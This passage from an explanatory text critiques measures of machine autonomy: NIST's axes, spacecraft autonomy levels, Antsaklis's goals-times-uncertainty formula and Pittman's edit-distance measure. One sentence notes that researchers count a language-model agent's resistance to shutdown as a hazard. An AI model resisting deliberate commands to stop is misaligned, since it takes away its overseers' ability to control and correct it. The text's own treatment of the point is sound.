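The formula also counts only tasks that the operator used to do. If an agent runs experiments that nobody had time for before, they add nothing to its score. The formula doesn't subtract anything for new work the engineer has to do, such as reviewing the agent's changes. At the plant, the new work was mostly switching the agents on and off, but with a coding agent it could take up a large part of the day.

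Self-preservation also has an open-ended denominator. The plant's list had only three typical kinds of trouble, but a coding agent can run into a missing file, an expired password, a full disk or a test that fails intermittently, and every program it connects to can fail in new ways.

Foreman and colleagues set 100% on the strategy axis at the "theoretical limit" of what a system can do. That limit is meaningful for a turbine, which can never produce more power than the falling water supplies. Nobody can calculate the corresponding limit for a program that books flights or edits photographs, so a score of 75% has no clear meaning for such a program.

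Coordination is the measure that transfers best to software agents, because an assessor can tell whether an agent takes instructions from several engineers and whether it notices that another agent is editing the same file. The descriptions in the plant's judgment table fit these cases about as loosely as they fit the turbines.

The assessor could still measure operator independence if she gave up on a complete list. She might take the 40 bug reports that arrived in one month and find that the agent resolved 22 (55%) without help. This percentage has a fixed denominator and anyone can check it, but it describes only one team's bugs in one month. OpenAI's completion share has the same strength and weakness.

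### Can an ant and a robot share a level?

People often asked the NIST group whether a fully autonomous ant and a fully autonomous robot have the same level of autonomy. Huang and colleagues give two possible answers. If one scale covers everything, both could be at the top for human independence, because neither needs a person, and they would differ only in the complexity of their missions and environments. If levels are relative, each applies only within its own class, so the ant's 10 can't be compared with the robot's 10.

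One could object that the ant doesn't belong on the scale, because the NIST definition of autonomy concerns goals that someone assigns to a system, and nobody assigns goals to an ant. A low intervention share is meaningful only if there was a job during which somebody might have had to intervene, since without that condition even a stone would get a perfect score.

The same difficulty arises when a machine is compared with another machine instead of an ant. Huang and colleagues ask whether a ground vehicle should get a lower score because it can't fly, and whether an amphibious vehicle should outrank both a car and a boat. On one universal scale, the amphibious vehicle would probably score higher because it can work in more environments. A buyer who relied on that score to choose a vehicle for patrolling a car park would pay for a hull the job doesn't need.

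Relative levels avoid this but need a set of classes. The group considered sorting machines by domain (such as air or sea), environment, size, mission or military programme. It also asked how narrow the classes should be, for instance whether fixed-wing and rotary-wing aircraft need separate ones. The ant problem returns if the classes are broad, but if they are very narrow, every machine is the most autonomous in its class.

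Huang and colleagues left the choice open and advised each programme to set its required levels only after it understood the mission and the environment. A buyer can define the class by the job. The water company can fairly compare any vehicles that could inspect its tunnel, whatever their size or shape, and has no reason to rank them against machines that can't do the job.

### When a dimension changes its meaning

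Even within one domain, an axis with the same name can measure different things. In the NIST framework, environmental complexity mainly describes the place where a system works. Norton and colleagues turned it into a score for the drone, with 0 for one that can't perform efficiently even in simple surroundings. They also changed human independence, writing in their data report that a drone gets a higher value on that axis if it can perform more difficult tasks. A drone that became more agile but needed just as much help could therefore look more independent, a mixing of measures that the NIST group created three axes to avoid.

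A quality can be desirable in one domain and undesirable in another. Self-preservation is a merit in a drone or a power plant because it means safe recovery from faults, but researchers treat a language-model agent's resistance to shutdown as a hazard. A single definition of self-preservation for all these machines should include only recovery from faults, not resistance to deliberate commands to stop.

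Cooperation is another such quality, since it raises a drone's level on Clough's scale but lowers an agent's share of control on Barber and Martin's measure. Anyone comparing domains therefore has to state whether a high score on each axis is good. In the radar graph for the plant, a high score is assumed to be good on all four axes.

### Levels for spacecraft

Spacecraft engineers have recently adapted the familiar levels to a domain with its own constraints. A spacecraft is far from its controllers, nobody can repair its hardware, and its contact with the ground suffers from delays and gaps. Baker and Phillips (2025), in *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy*, modelled their six levels on those for cars and aircraft. In paraphrase, they are:

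| Level | What the spacecraft does | What the ground does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Switches to a safe mode when something goes wrong | Analyses everything else and commands every action |
| 1 | Monitors its own condition and surroundings | Checks that analysis and still commands every action |
| 2 | Forecasts risks and plans how to deal with them | Decides whether to act on the plans |
| 3 | Deals with faults and risks without approval, and proposes mission plans | Approves or rejects the mission plans |
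| 4 | Makes and carries out mission plans, then reports | Monitors on a regular schedule and helps set the mission's parameters |
| 5 | Sets its own mission parameters as well | Looks in occasionally |

A drone at level 0 on Clough's scale does nothing by itself, whereas a spacecraft at level 0 already detects problems and puts itself in a safe mode, because it might otherwise be lost before anyone on the ground noticed.

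The abilities also come in a different order. Clough's drone has to follow and switch between ready-made plans before it gets credit for handling faults. The spacecraft may deal with faults alone at level 3 but can't carry out its own mission plans without approval until level 4. Each order makes sense in its own domain, because a drone's crew may be able to take over when something breaks, while a spacecraft's crew may not hear about it in time.

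The levels don't include communication delay, though it determines which level a mission needs. Suppose a fault will destroy an instrument in ten minutes. A level 2 satellite in continuous contact with a ground station can send its plan down and get approval within seconds. A radio signal from Mars takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Earth, so the same exchange takes about 6 to 44 minutes. A level 2 spacecraft at Mars would usually lose the instrument while waiting for permission, so the mission needs level 3. A satellite in low orbit could have the same problem if the fault occurred between passes over a ground station.

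Baker and Phillips list four functions of every autonomous system: survival, mission success, working with others (which they call "collective") and making sense of new situations. Survival and working with others correspond roughly to the plant's self-preservation and coordination. Baker and Phillips add, as the plant's axis does not, that a system may sacrifice a part to save the whole, as a fuse burns out to protect a circuit. If a group of ten satellites gives up one to keep the other nine working, the lost satellite has failed at survival but the group has succeeded, so an assessor has to choose whether to score the satellite or the group.

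Baker and Phillips apply the same six levels to a group as a whole. They object that Clough's scale implies that each drone must reach level 4 or 5 by itself before it can join a group, which seems too restrictive for satellites. A simple satellite that only relays messages could be essential to a group that plans its own missions. They also report that Clough moved the border between single drones and groups up by one level between his first and final versions, which suggests that where he placed groups on the scale was partly a matter of choice.

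The ground station has a separate scale, also from 0 to 5, based on whether people or software do the work there. A mission with a level 1 spacecraft and a level 5 ground station would need almost no people, even though the spacecraft would still receive commands for every action. The spacecraft's level alone is therefore a poor guide to how many staff a mission needs.

Baker and Phillips intend the levels for lawmakers, officials and the public. They concede that the descriptions contain undefined terms and offer little help to people who design spacecraft. They also regard autonomy as a continuous scale and divide it into six levels for convenience. Their adaptation succeeds mainly because its aims are modest. They keep the structure of the car levels but rewrite the content of each one, and they don't claim that a level 3 satellite is equivalent to a level 3 car.

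### Goals multiplied by uncertainties

Rewriting a scale for every domain gives up on comparing machines from different domains. Antsaklis proposed a general measure that would allow such comparisons. It ignores sensors, software and movement, and turns his definition of autonomy, as achieving goals under uncertainty without outside help, into a product:

level of autonomy = measure of goals × measure of uncertainties

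The formula gives 0 to a machine that achieves nothing, however tough it is. It also gives 0 to a machine that faces no uncertainty, because an engineer could have programmed every step beforehand. The NIST group's washing machine therefore gets a low score without a special rule, and the formula can be applied to a turbine or a coding agent as easily as to a drone.

The difficulty is in counting. Suppose the water company compares two tunnel vehicles, and simply counts goals and uncertainties:

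| Vehicle | Goals | Uncertainties | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4: photograph the walls, map the tunnel, test the water, return | 3: silt, debris, currents | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| B | 2: photograph the walls, return | 7: silt, debris, currents, cold, darkness, a weak battery, a lost link | 2 × 7 = 14 |

B scores higher. But testing the water might mean measuring its temperature, acidity and oxygen. If the company lists these as three goals, A has six goals and scores 18, more than B. If someone then divides debris into bricks, branches and shopping trolleys, both vehicles gain two uncertainties, which adds 12 points to A's score and 4 to B's.

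Antsaklis proposes that the measure of goals reflect their importance and complexity as well as their number, and that the measure of uncertainties reflect their size and frequency. These requirements are sensible, but they need weights, as every composite score does, and there is no rule for setting them.

He also suggests *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty from information theory, as the second factor. Debris that is equally likely to be in any of eight places has an entropy of log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and a battery with an even chance of failing has an entropy of log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Entropy puts both on a common scale without relying on anyone's judgment, but it rates the debris as three times as uncertain as the battery, although only a battery failure can strand the vehicle at the bottom of the tunnel. Calculating it also requires the probabilities, which a company seldom knows for a tunnel that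 no one has inspected.

A vehicle may also achieve different goals under different conditions. Antsaklis takes the combination with the largest product. If a vehicle achieves four goals despite silt alone, and two goals despite silt, debris and currents, the products are 4 × 1 = 4 and 2 × 3 = 6, so its autonomy is 6. A buyer cannot tell from that number that the vehicle achieves two fewer goals when debris and currents are also present.

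Antsaklis tries the formula on the six SAE levels for cars. He gives every level the same 10 points for goals, on the ground that the goal is always to drive as well as a person under normal road conditions. He then chooses values for uncertainty that rise from 0.1 at level 0 to 10 at level 5. In another version of the formula, he divides the goals by the outside intervention that the system needs, and he tries a second set of values for it:

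| SAE level | Uncertainty | Goals × uncertainty | Intervention, second set | Goals / intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 8 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 40 | 6 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 6 | 60 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 80 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 100 |

A level 4 car has 80% of the autonomy of a level 5 car by one calculation and 5% by the other. Antsaklis notes that the values change but doesn't say which set is right. Neither set comes from data on cars. The levels are in the same order in both sets, and that order was already in the SAE scale.

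Antsaklis stresses that an airport train on fixed rails faces far fewer uncertainties than a car in a city. A level 4 robotaxi confined to a few quiet streets likewise faces fewer uncertainties than one that covers a whole city, but his calculation gives both 8 out of 10. The formula would rank the two sensibly if someone measured the uncertainties directly instead of inferring them from the SAE level.

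The two versions of the formula are equivalent only if uncertainty and intervention are exact inverses, which Antsaklis assumes. The assumption is reasonable for two machines that face the same conditions. He compares a simple thermostat, which residents have to adjust whenever they go out or go to bed, with a smart one that senses whether anyone is home. If residents adjust the simple thermostat four times a day and the smart one once a day, the smart one is four times as autonomous by this measure.

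The assumption fails when the conditions differ. The washing machine faces almost no uncertainty and needs almost no intervention. It gets 1 point for its goal and the minimum of 0.1 for the other factor, so it scores 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 by one version and 1 / 0.1 = 10 by the other. Dividing by intervention would also raise the score of a robotaxi in a quiet suburb, since easy streets would count as evidence of robust software.

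The formula is most convincing when no multiplication is needed. If two vehicles achieve the same goals and one withstands everything the other withstands and more, it is more autonomous under any method of counting. Antsaklis calls this comparison perhaps straightforward and says that comparisons become more complex when the goals also differ. A turbine and a coding agent have no goals in common, so the measure can produce a number for each but provides no good basis for comparing them.

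### Distance from human behaviour

All the measures so far require inside knowledge, such as the machine's goals, its software or its operator's log. An army that sees an unfamiliar drone overhead has none of this. In *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, Pittman (2024) proposes to infer a machine's level of autonomy only by watching it.

The method needs a table of how people perform each action, such as turning a car. An observer records the machine's actions as one string of symbols and the human version as another, then calculates the *edit distance* between them, which is the smallest number of changes, such as adding, deleting or replacing a symbol, needed to turn one into the other. The greater the distance, the more autonomous the machine is supposed to be. A distance below 2 means at least level 1 on a five-level scale, a distance from 2 to 2.9 means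 at least level 2, and so on up to level 5, which ends at 5.9.

Suppose the table records that people drive forward, slow down, turn left and drive forward (FSLF). An observer sees a car go forward, turn left, slow down and go forward (FLSF). Replacing two symbols turns one string into the other, so the distance is 2 and the car is at level 2 or higher. But the driver may be a person learning to drive who braked too late.

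It isn't clear why behaving unlike a person should indicate autonomy. A remote-controlled drone may fly strangely because its radio link is slow or because it is broken. Conversely, engineers often want a robotaxi to drive like a careful human so that other drivers can predict what it will do. If they succeeded completely, its distance from human behaviour would be 0 and it would get the lowest autonomy level. Pittman took the idea of comparing strings from Wolschke and colleagues, who used edit distance to create tests for automated vehicles. That use doesn't require unusual behaviour to be a sign of autonomy.

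Another problem is that the method keeps only actions that appear in the human table, and calculates a distance only if the machine and the person performed the same set of actions. If a car spun on the spot, which no ordinary driver can do, the method would remove that action from the record and so discard the clearest evidence that the machine was behaving unlike a person.

The distance also grows with the length of the observation. If the learner makes the same late-braking turn three times in a row, and each change counts as 1, the distance is 6, just past the end of the scale. Dividing by the number of actions would fix this, but the scale would still have no level 0. Pittman says the result is only a minimum, since watching a machine can't reveal everything it can do, but even a minimum of level 1 is too high for an ordinary car with a person at the wheel.

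Pittman reports no experiment and presents the measure as a theoretical framework. He acknowledges that it depends on good sensors, that it works only for actions with a recorded human equivalent, and that an adversary could deceive it. An adversary could make a remote-controlled drone look autonomous by flying it erratically.

One of the earlier measures that Pittman summarises, by Meakin (2021), is more directly connected to autonomy. It takes the number of changes in the environment, subtracts the number of times a supervisor intervened, and divides the result by the number of changes. If the environment changes 100 times and the supervisor intervenes 5 times, the score is 95%. Calculating it requires a record of the supervisor's actions, which Pittman's observer doesn't have.

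A simple trial could show whether edit distance is an adequate substitute. Researchers could film robotaxis and ordinary cars on the same streets, calculate the distance for each, and check whether the robotaxis score higher. They should include learner drivers and cars under remote control, because these are the most likely to drive strangely without being autonomous.
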